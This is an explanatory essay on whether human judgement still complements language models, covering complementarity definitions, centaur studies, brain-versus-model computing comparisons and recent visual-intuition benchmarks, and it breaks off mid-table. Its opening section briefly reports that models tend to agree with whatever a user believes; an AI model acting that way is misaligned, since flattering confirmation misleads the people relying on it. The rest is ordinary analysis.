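# Whether human judgement still complements language models

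## What the claim of complementarity says

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system together can make better decisions than either could alone. The usual argument is that people have intuition and a sense of context, while models can process more data than anyone could read and carry out computations that nobody could do by hand. Each is strong where the other is weak, so the best decisions should come from the two together. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which an AI system might detect patterns in large amounts of data that a doctor would miss, while the doctor is better at the causal interpretation needed to make sense of them. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case for large language models, the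 systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also warns that the interaction can amplify the weaknesses of both sides, for instance when a user is looking for confirmation and the model tends to agree with whatever the user believes. Complementarity is a common reason for keeping a person in charge of decisions in medicine, law and lending, and it is at issue in a 2026 dispute over whether doctors should stay in the loop.

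A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them. Developers first tune these numbers on an enormous body of writing so that the network predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. At that stage the network can only continue a text. People then compare its answers, and developers train it to give the kind they prefer more often. Newer models also learn to reason in writing before they answer, and to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

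### Symbiosis and augmentation

The argument is much older than LLMs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership of people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. In 1957 he had kept a record of his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds seeing what they meant. He expected computers to do this preparation, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses, judged the results and dealt with the rare situations that programs did not cover. Computers would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary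 status". That part of the forecast has held up poorly, since both are now among the tasks at which machines most often beat experts.

Licklider promised that the partnership would think more effectively "than man alone". This promise is weaker than it looks, because a partnership can fulfil it and still do worse than the model alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a person working alone gets 70% of cases right, a model working alone gets 85%, and the person with the model's advice gets 80%. The person's ten-point gain is augmentation, which means that a person decides better with a model than without it. Complementarity requires the team to beat the better single judge, meaning whichever of the two is more accurate alone. In this example that is the model, so the team would have to get more than 85% right. It falls five points short of the model, and over 1,000 cases it makes 200 mistakes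 where the model alone would have made 150.

Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, write the condition as

$$F(\pi) > \max\{F(\pi_H), F(\pi_M)\}$$

where $\pi$ is the team's way of deciding, $\pi_H$ the person's, $\pi_M$ the machine's, and $F$ any measure of how good the decisions are. In 1960 the distinction hardly mattered. A computer alone could decide almost nothing, so the person was always the better single judge. Once the model is the stronger of the two, augmentation and complementarity come apart, and evidence for the first stops being evidence for the second. Hemmer and colleagues point out that studies showing a benefit to people often do not check whether the team also beat the AI system, and that in most experiments it did not.

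### The centaur

In the best-known recent version of the argument, Saghafian and Idan argue that the future of AI in many fields lies with "centaurs", which combine human intuition with formal analysis. The name comes from a form of chess in which people played with computer help. They define intuition as unconscious pattern recognition, following the psychologists Herbert Simon and Daniel Kahneman. Statistical rules do better when data are plentiful and time is not short, but intuition can do better when data are missing, when the case is unlike earlier ones, or when someone must decide at once. Drawing on the psychology literature, they accept that an expert's intuition deserves trust only after long practice in a stable environment with reliable feedback.

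Their centaur, though, is a single model whose training includes records of human intuition, such as preferences, opinions and past decisions, rather than a person working beside a machine. They say LLMs have already become centaurs because developers train them on human feedback. So the centaur argument could be correct and still give no reason for a person to be present when the decision is made.

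This is clear in the study they rely on most, *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, in which Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues worked with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not; guessing scores 50%. The clinicians' judgement scored 57.11%, the best algorithm 84.00%, and the centaur 86.42%. The score for clinicians' judgement comes from a formula. Thirty-eight clinicians gave 125 risk estimates for 83 patients, using exactly the data the algorithm had. The researchers fitted a linear equation to those estimates and used it to calculate what clinicians would have said about all 1,537 transplants. To make the centaur, they gave the algorithm these calculated judgements as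 one more input.

Dean and colleagues conclude that the clinicians contributed unique and complementary information, but that seems too strong. The equation uses only facts that the algorithm already had, so it cannot have added a new fact about any patient. More plausibly, it added useful guidance on how to weigh those facts, which the algorithm had not learned from so few patients. Once the equation exists, nobody needs to ask a clinician again. The study also tested the ordinary arrangement, in which clinicians revised their estimates after seeing the algorithm's. Their AUC rose from 55.03% to 61.24%, which is augmentation but still far below the algorithm's score. The transplant specialists did far better, going from 64.82% to 87.68%, but there were only twelve of them.

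### Prediction, judgement and action

"Deciding" covers several activities, and a person might be needed for one and not for another. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, separate them. Prediction is estimating how likely each possible state of the world is. Judgement, in their narrow sense, is working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. Action is then choosing whatever has the best expected payoff:

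$$\max_{x} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

Here $x$ is the action, $\theta$ is the unknown state, and $s$ is the available evidence. Prediction supplies the probabilities $F$, and judgement supplies the payoffs $u$.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model estimates a 5% chance of fraud, and that approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500. Approving then has an expected cost of $25. If refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost goodwill, refusing has an expected cost of $19, so the bank should refuse. If the lost goodwill is worth $30, refusing has an expected cost of $28.50, so the bank should approve, even though the prediction is the same. Similarly, a scan report that gives a one-in-three chance of a malignant tumour does not determine how bad a needless biopsy is compared with a missed cancer.

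Agrawal and colleagues explicitly assume that only humans can judge, because an AI system has no way to work out a utility function that resides with people. As a claim about ability, this has weakened, because training on human feedback is a way of learning what people prefer. It may still be true that people should set the payoffs, but that would depend on whose interests are at stake, which accuracy scores cannot settle. In everyday language, a doctor's diagnosis is called clinical judgement, but in Agrawal and colleagues' terms it is a prediction. Most experiments on "human judgement" also test predictions.

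### Where people and machines differ

Rastogi and colleagues give the most systematic list of the differences that might make a partnership worthwhile, sorted by stage of the decision.

| Stage | People | Machine-learning models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task definition | Several aims at once, some of them hard to write down | One measurable target, often a stand-in for the real aim |
| Input | Unrecorded facts, such as how a patient looks; a lifetime of varied experience | A fixed set of recorded facts from very many past cases |
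| Internal processing | Causal theories, rules of thumb, learning from a few examples | Statistical patterns, sensitivity to small numerical differences, a need for large samples |
| Output | A wide choice of actions, explanations that other people find meaningful, answers that vary from day to day | A fixed menu of answers, the same answer to the same input, high speed |

The stand-in targets can cause harm. One tool in American hospitals estimated how much care patients needed from the cost of their past care, and this contributed to worse decisions for Black patients than for white ones.

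The list dates from just before ChatGPT, and an LLM does not fit neatly into the right-hand column. It accepts free text, and often images, rather than a fixed set of facts. It can pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, and it can request more information. Passerini and colleagues note that LLMs may also give different answers to the same question, or to one worded slightly differently, which is a weakness people have too. The differences between people and the machine learning of 2022 therefore don't necessarily hold for LLMs.

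Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in either the information that the person and the machine have or their capabilities for processing it. In one of their experiments, people valued houses with the help of a model that used a table of figures. The people could also see a photograph, and the team did better than either did alone. Explaining this advantage requires no theory of how brains and computers differ, and the advantage lasts only until someone gives the model the photograph.

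The best way to combine two judges' answers depends on how the judges differ. Rastogi and colleagues distinguish giving each case to one judge from blending both judges' answers on every case. In a simulation with ten relevant facts, they varied how many facts the judges shared. When the judges shared none, the best policy relied heavily on blending. As the overlap grew, the best policy moved towards picking one judge per case. Their method finds the best possible weights, so its results are an upper limit on how well a real team could do.

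### Whether complementarity is the right standard

Some philosophers doubt that a partnership should have to pass this test. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) raise four objections in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. First, the concept lacks a theory of how the two sets of answers are combined into one. Second, researchers can compute complementarity only in hindsight, once they know the right answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whom to believe about today's patient. Third, it is purely relative, so a person who is right 40% of the time and a model that is right 45% of the time achieve it by reaching 50% together, and an overall gain can hide a loss for some group of patients. Fourth, it ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

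They subtract a weighted cost from the gain, which gives $\Delta - \lambda c$. Here $\Delta$ is the reduction in error compared with the better single judge, $c$ is the cost of the collaboration, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement per unit of cost that the institution will accept. They imagine a forensic examiner who checks voice recordings with a software tool and nearly always agrees with it. Consulting further might remove a few errors, but each extra round takes the examiner's time, delays other cases and has to be defended under cross-examination, so the laboratory may reasonably decide against it.

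Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence among several that a human-AI pair is reliable. A patient diagnosed by a doctor working with an AI system wants to know whether their joint diagnoses are reliable. A record of the pair outperforming both the doctor and the AI system alone supports that, as do tests on outside data, staff training, and checks after every software update. They advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because institutions would then optimise for a yes-or-no comparison and neglect the other evidence.

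Their most telling case is a perfect model. No team can beat it, so complementarity is impossible, yet a team in which the person simply accepts its answers is completely reliable. A team can therefore fail the test because the model is very good, even though nothing is wrong with the partnership. The test still applies when the reason for involving a person is to make decisions more accurate. The team then has to beat whichever of the person or the model is more accurate alone. If the model is perfect, greater accuracy can't be a reason to involve a person.

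### The premises

The argument from "people and models are different" to "they should decide together" needs five premises:

1. People and models are different kinds of computing machine.
2. Because of this, they are good at different things.
3. Because they are good at different things, they go wrong on different cases.
4. There is a workable way to combine their answers so that the right one usually prevails.
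5. All of this remains true as models improve.

Each premise can be false even if the ones before it are true. Different ways of working need not produce different strengths. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one work on different principles, but both add correctly. Different strengths need not mean different mistakes either. Suppose again that the person is right in 70 of 100 cases and the model in 85. If the person also fails on the 15 cases the model gets wrong, the person can't correct any of the model's mistakes. If the person gets 10 of those 15 right, someone who always knew which of the two to believe could reach 95%. But the model is also right in 25 cases where the person is wrong. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would give about 77%, which is worse than always using the model's answer. The fourth premise therefore has to be that there is a way to tell the 10 cases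 from the 25 before anyone knows the answers.

Licklider never relied on the fifth. He thought it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own, and he expected the partnership to last until they did. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to build the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten, or five hundred.

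## How a brain and a language model differ as computing machines

The easiest of the five premises to support is that people and models are different kinds of computing machine. They differ by factors of thousands or more on several measures. The figures below are rough, and some compare things that are only loosely alike. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word.

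| Quantity | Person | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | About 20 watts | Up to 10 million watts for a large system |
| Signalling | A typical neuron fires between once in ten seconds and a few times a second | A chip's clock ticks more than a billion times a second |
| Operations per second | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ would probably be enough to match a brain | About $10^{13}$ for one conversation at 100 tokens a second |
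| Deliberate output | About 10 bits a second | About 400 bits a second at the same speed |
| Material held ready for use | About seven items | Up to a million tokens |
| Language met in learning | 10 million to 350 million words, depending on age | 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens |

### Power, speed and operations

The power figures come from a talk by Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor who works on AI and neuroscience (Digital Watch, *Keynote-Surya Ganguli*, 2026). Ten million watts can only be the power used by a large installation that is training a model or serving a great many users, so a single answer uses far less energy than the comparison suggests. Ganguli attributes the gap to digital chips making every intermediate step fast and reliable, which the laws of thermodynamics require a lot of energy to do. Brains use slow, unreliable steps and still reach an answer in time to act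 on it.

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, are much slower than the parts of a chip. Their impulses travel at roughly 100 metres a second along the fastest nerve fibres, while signals between chips travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The brain can still be a powerful computer because it has about $10^{11}$ neurons working in parallel, with $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections (synapses) between them.

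Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second would let a computer match the brain at any task. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he finds $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ plausible. A shorter version, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the calculation. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ impulses reach synapses every second. Assuming it takes 1 to 100 operations to model the effect of each impulse gives the range. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%.

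Other estimates scale up from models of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need about $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations per second, which scales to $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ for the whole brain. Scaling up an older, simpler model of the retina gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$. *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a 2026 MIT talk by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, instead assumes one operation per synapse per millisecond. With Carlsmith's synapse counts, this gives $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second.

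Even a precise figure would only show how much computing power is enough to match the brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to.

A model's computation is easier to estimate than a brain's. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), of which it uses 55 billion for any one token. Each of those 55 billion requires roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 110 billion operations. At 100 tokens a second, one conversation uses about $10^{13}$ operations per second, which is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a brain. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering, so training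 on 20 trillion tokens took roughly $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A brain working at $10^{15}$ operations per second would perform about $10^{24}$ in thirty years. The brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so these estimates don't show that either machine has more computation available.

### Getting information in and out

The contrast is much clearer for deliberate output. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on information at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A shuffled pack of cards can be in about $2^{226}$ orders, so its order holds about 226 bits, and a champion who memorised one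 in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The paper's estimates range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The senses, by contrast, collect about a billion bits a second.

The estimate of 10 bits a second counts only choices that affect the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious control, such as walking, could give much higher rates. So the estimate is fair for deliberate choice but probably poor for everything the brain does.

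Deliberate choice is what matters when a person and a model work together, because they communicate through speech and text. Zheng and Meister estimate that speech at a comfortable listening pace carries about 13 bits a second. A doctor who spends ten minutes describing a patient to a model therefore passes on less than 8,000 bits, or about one kilobyte. Reading is also slow. Zheng and Meister put it at between 28 and 45 bits a second, while a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 400, by the same calculation used for the typist. A person who has to check every word will fall behind a single model, and a developer can run thousands of copies.

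People can also keep only a few things in mind at once. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020) gives the psychologist George Miller's classic estimate of seven items, plus or minus two. The nearest equivalent in a model is the context window, the stretch of text it can consult while producing an answer. For Nemotron 3 Ultra this is a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The two limits are in different units, though, since one "item" for an experienced doctor may be a whole syndrome that took years to learn. The length of a context window also measures only how much text the model can consult, not how well it will use a detail on page 900.

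### Words and tokens

Language models are trained on far more language than people encounter. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) estimate in *Baby Scale* that a young child encounters between 10 million and 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million words by age 13, compared with 15 trillion training tokens for Meta's Llama 3. By college age the total is about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). The Chinese model Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Converted to words, that is still more than 70,000 times the college-age total.

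The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because a child gets much more than words. A child who hears "the cup fell" may also see the cup, hear it break and notice that somebody is cross. Feng and colleagues trained small models on about 2.8 million tokens of speech from videos filmed from children's point of view in 20 families. One model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and scored 50% on a test of everyday knowledge about the physical and social world. This fits the idea that children learn such knowledge mostly from sources other than language, although the model was also trained on much less speech than a child hears.

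Language models also need so much data partly because of how developers choose it. Ganguli points out that after a billion random sentences, the next one adds almost nothing. When his group selected training examples that each added something new, the error rate fell exponentially with the amount of data, much faster than it usually does. Inefficient learning may therefore be due more to current training methods than to digital machines.

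### How a model produces an answer

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a typical recent design, M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax. To answer a question, the system goes through the following steps:

1. A program splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 200,064.
2. The network turns each token into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. The numbers pass through 62 layers in order. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms the result. For the second operation every layer has 256 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for any one token. As a result, only 9.8 billion of the model's 229.9 billion parameters are at work on each token.
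4. After the last layer, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
5. The system picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next.

A language model does nearly the same amount of computation for each token, whatever the question. Attention takes more work as the text gets longer, but every token goes through 62 layers, whether the question is about the capital of France or the proof of a theorem. By contrast, people take longer to make a choice as the amount of information in the options rises, a relationship known as Hick's law, which *Artificial Stupidity* also describes. For example, choosing among eight equally likely options takes longer than choosing between two.

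Models can get round this limit by writing out their reasoning. A model that must immediately give the product of 37 and 48 has to do all the work in one pass through its layers. If it can write first, it can work out that 37 times 40 is 1,480 and 37 times 8 is 296, then add them to get 1,776. Each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and later passes can build on it. Over a thousand tokens of reasoning, M2 runs 62,000 layers of computation in sequence, compared with 62 for a single token. Developers can control how much a model reasons, and NVIDIA lists "reasoning budget control" among the features of Nemotron 3 Ultra.

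A language model that writes out its reasoning can do both quick pattern recognition and slow, step-by-step thought. An old way of dividing the work gave the first to the machine and the second to the person, which made some sense when a network had to answer in a single pass.

### Three limits on human minds

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, argues from three physical constraints to human abilities. People have limited time, they have one brain each with a fixed capacity, and they cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. He works out what a mind would need to cope with each constraint.

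People have to learn from few examples because their time is limited. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would probably be killed before seeing enough of them. A learner with limited data has to rely more on what Griffiths calls inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that influences what the learner concludes. A newborn gazelle, which can run soon after birth, relies on it heavily. In people, evolution may have done some of what developers do when they train a model on a huge body of text.

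When computation is limited, it helps to break problems into parts. Computer scientists have shown that any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have little pattern and fill a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They first complete an easier stage, such as one side, and then apply memorised sequences that fit in a short booklet. A machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the end and would not need stages. This may be why some machine moves in Go have seemed alien to expert players, who could not identify any intermediate goal the moves served.

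Griffiths describes the general problem as one of choosing how to think:

$$\max_{c}\left[\max_{a} E_{p_c(x \mid a)}\,u(x) - \text{cost}(c)\right]$$

Here $c$ is a way of thinking through the problem, $a$ is an action, $x$ is an outcome and $u(x)$ is how good that outcome is. $p_c$ stands for the probabilities the person arrives at by thinking that way. This formula resembles Agrawal and colleagues' formula for a decision, with a penalty added for the thinking. An error can be worth accepting if avoiding it would take too much thought.

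Some well-known human biases look more sensible given that people can imagine only a few possible outcomes before deciding. In his 2019 talk *Humans*, Griffiths uses the example of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who decided whether to play by imagining ten outcomes, each drawn at its true odds, would fail to imagine the fatal one about 16% of the time. Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes makes that mistake rare, but it also makes people worry too much about sharks and plane crashes.

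People can pass only a limited amount of information to one another, so they need language, teaching and institutions. A person can't copy an expert's brain but can read what the expert wrote, or take lessons chosen to make the best use of limited time. Specialists can each learn one part of a large subject. Each generation therefore starts from what earlier ones found out. A modern Go player, for example, can draw on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

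Griffiths's account explains well why people have these abilities, but it supports complementarity less than it might seem to. He says that a "flavor of intelligence" will remain uniquely human, but a flavour is a way of solving problems, and having a unique one does not imply that people will solve any particular problem better. In his diagram, the problems people face are a subset of those that machines might face. For example, a space probe with little power and a slow radio link would have all three limits, and its designers might want it to think rather like a person.

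A faster learner may still know less when a decision has to be made. A doctor may learn a great deal from their first patient with a rare disease, but a model may already have trained on hundreds of published cases. That prior training can help the model even though it learned from those cases far less efficiently than the doctor would have. Efficient learning gives people an advantage when a case is new to both them and the model, or when the relevant experience is missing from the training data.

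Models face limits too. Each step of written reasoning takes time and energy, so using fewer steps is now useful for models as well as people, and models often split long problems into parts. Griffiths's own argument implies that machines and people should become more alike as their constraints become more similar.

### Mortal and digital computation

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the standard method for training neural networks, starts from the same limit on communication but reaches a conclusion less favourable to people. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts two ways of building a machine that learns. One, which brains use, relies on low-power analogue hardware and exploits the quirks of each device. This saves a lot of energy, but what the machine learns is useful only on the hardware that learned it. Hinton calls this computation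 "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the device. Another device can acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, which is how education works.

Digital computing keeps software separate from hardware. That takes more energy and precise manufacturing, but it lets the same model run on any number of machines. During training, thousands of copies can each process different data and calculate how their parameters should change. The system averages these changes, so every copy learns from all the data. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

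Stored at four bits per parameter, a model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra takes up 2.2 trillion bits. A data centre can copy that in minutes, but at the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for people, it would take about 7,000 years. Human teaching can be much more efficient than this suggests, because the pupil already has a brain much like the teacher's and needs only what is new. But there is no way to combine what a thousand students have learned by averaging their brains.

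Pooling happens only while developers are training the model. After release, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model loses what it picks up in a conversation when the conversation ends, unless the developers have arranged to store it. A nurse who learns on Monday that a thermometer reads too high, by contrast, still knows it on Tuesday. Copies of a model also share its faults, so they tend to make the same mistake on the same case, whereas doctors may disagree. The differences between doctors are partly a result of mortal computation, and they can be useful when several people judge the same case.

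Hinton sees this contrast as a reason to expect machines to overtake people at acquiring knowledge. Brains still use less energy, but that affects how much a decision costs, not whether it is correct. How cost should affect who does the work is an economic question, which also bears on whether complementarity will last.

### Different hardware and the same function

None of these differences shows that either machine is unable to do what the other does. In a February 2026 interview on the physicist Sean Carroll's site, Preposterous Universe, Griffiths explains this with three levels of description proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr. The top level is the problem the system is solving, the middle is the procedure it uses, and the bottom is the physical material that runs the procedure. Cells and silicon can run the same procedure, and different procedures can solve the same problem.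 The lookup table and the booklet both solve every Rubik's cube, but the table takes fewer moves and the booklet needs far less memory.

Carlsmith starts from the assumption that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can. This is reasonable, since the brain is a physical system and nobody has identified a step in its working that a computer could not imitate. But it doesn't show whether a model available today can do a given task. A hospital choosing between a doctor and a model has to test both, because it would learn very little from this assumption or from the fact that a brain runs on 20 watts.

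Networks that engineers trained to sort photographs into categories turned out to detect some of the same features as the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Carlsmith reports that they were also among the best available predictors of activity there. Two very different machines had arrived at partly similar methods because they were solving similar problems. The match was far from complete, however. The networks distinguished some pairs of images that people put in the same category and grouped together some that looked different to people.

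Griffiths says in the interview that a model and a child may use language equally well and still be "quite different" on the inside. For example, models of GPT-4's generation were better at counting the letters in a string of 30 than in a string of 29, because the number 30 appears more often on the internet. A person is unlikely to miscount for that reason. The mistake comes from training a network to predict text, and Griffiths adds that newer systems have ways to avoid it. The example illustrates why different training should lead to different errors, and how quickly a particular difference can disappear.

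Training also makes models more like people. Human brains produce text, so a network that learns to predict text is learning to imitate human outputs, which is education in Hinton's sense. Training on human feedback has the same effect. Models will learn some human mistakes this way, such as popular misconceptions and diagnoses that doctors habitually miss and therefore leave out of the records. A person and a model could both be wrong on those cases despite their different hardware, but how often this happens has to be measured.

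Researchers can deliberately give networks more human inductive biases. Griffiths and his colleague Tom McCoy use meta-learning, which searches for starting parameters that let a network learn a new language from a small amount of data. An inner procedure learns one language at a time, while an outer procedure adjusts the starting parameters so that learning goes well across many languages, roughly as evolution might have done for children. Griffiths expects networks with more human inductive biases to need less data and to be easier for their users to understand. He also expects them to be less likely to find solutions that people would not have found, which he sees as both an advantage and a drawback. Changes that make a model easier to understand may therefore also reduce what it can add to a partnership with people.

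## Whether people's advantage lies in intuition and context

The second premise of the argument is that people and models are good at different things. The most common version is that people supply intuition and a sense of context, while machines supply calculation. This is partly right at present, mainly for decisions that depend on making sense of what someone can see, but it is a poor general description of language models. It also uses "context" loosely, since the word can mean either having the facts about a situation or being able to use them.

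### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking from slow thinking, an idea known as dual-process theory. Fast thinking is automatic and takes little effort, as when someone recognises anger in a face. Slow thinking is deliberate, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. Kahneman popularised them as System 1 and System 2. People usually can't say how they reached a fast judgement, but they can write down the steps of a slow one and check them.

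A language model's single pass through its layers is fast pattern recognition, and it leaves no record of reasons. Assigning fast thinking to people and slow thinking to machines therefore fits language models less well than it fit the computers of Licklider's time, which followed explicit rules one step at a time. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) call an inference intuitive if it is fast, automatic, based on everyday experience, and available even when the reasons are hard to put into words. A single pass fits this definition well, except that the model's experience of everyday life is second-hand.

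Language models can make fast judgements and also reason slowly in writing, so they have both kinds of thinking that dual-process theory describes in people. The theory gives no reason to expect people's fast judgements to be better than a model's. Whose are better should depend on what each has had practice at, and a language model has had far more practice with text than with the physical world.

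### Judging by eye

Guo and colleagues tested visual intuition with 522 questions about images and video clips. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), a small plane stands in a hangar with several people around it, and the question is whether they are visitors or crew. The plane's access panels are open, so they are probably crew. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each answered "visitors" three times out of three. (Elorian is an AI company that helped build the test.)

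Twenty people answered the questions in their own words and got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%. On the 63 questions where people said they were unsure, they still got 85.7% right, as one would expect if they were relying on intuition.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the models by cause and attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced. Another 41% came from failing to infer something the picture did not directly show, such as a hidden object or a motive, and only 5% came from faulty logic. More written reasoning was therefore of limited use. It generally helped GPT-6 Astra, but on questions about what had happened before the moment shown, its score fell by 14 points when reasoning effort was raised from the second of four levels to the third. Software that let the models zoom in and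 look again helped more, raising Claude Fable 5.1's score from 41.2% to 57.7% on a subset of 388 questions. Across the models tested, however, it barely reduced errors in judging depth.

The selection of questions favoured people. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and each was kept only if three reviewers in turn agreed on the answer. A test needs clear answers, but this rule removes most of the questions on which human intuition is divided. For questions about people's feelings and intentions, Guo and colleagues treat the score as a measure of agreement with the annotators, not of what the people shown actually felt or intended. The gap between people and models is also closing quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5%, Opus 5 30.5% and Opus 5.5 44.6%, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test came out in October 2026.

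Models already do better than people at some other kinds of visual judgement. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement from images. On questions about which objects were closer or further to the left, people were right 87.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. On questions about whether objects lay within a given distance of one another, people dropped to 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra to 85.6%. When something in the scene moved, people got 84% of questions right if the movement didn't affect the answer but only 68.5% if it did, mainly because they failed to update their picture of the scene. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but a 14-point lead on the distance questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines have no intuition for space.

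Even the best models still make absurd-looking visual mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people should find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right across repeated attempts for only 85.8% of the groups. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects.

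Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so it overstates how often models fail at simple things. Consistency is also hard for people. Someone who gets 97% of such questions right, and slips at random, would get all four in a group right only about 89% of the time, even with a single attempt at each. Counting does seem to be a real weakness, though. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 61.8% of counting questions on all three attempts, compared with 16% of questions across the whole test. Both figures predate GPT-6 Astra's results.

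People seem to have lost their lead on text-only questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some of them trick questions. Its creators reported that a sample of only nine people scored 83.7%, and that Claude Fable, then the best model, scored 81.9%. They have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model they tested.

People's intuition now gives them an advantage mostly in interpreting scenes. That is valuable on a hospital ward or a building site, but it helps little when someone has to decide from the same written file as the model.

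### Choosing under uncertainty

Intuition might also help when the odds are unknown or the situation keeps changing, because people then have less information to calculate with. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with three standard psychology tasks in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They recruited 360 people at two Chinese universities, 120 for each task, and gave the same instructions to five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

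| Task | What the player does | Scores | How behaviour differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa Gambling Task | Picks a card from one of four decks, 80 times; two decks pay more per card but are worse in the long run, which players must discover | All five models beat people | Models stuck more consistently to the deck that had done best so far |
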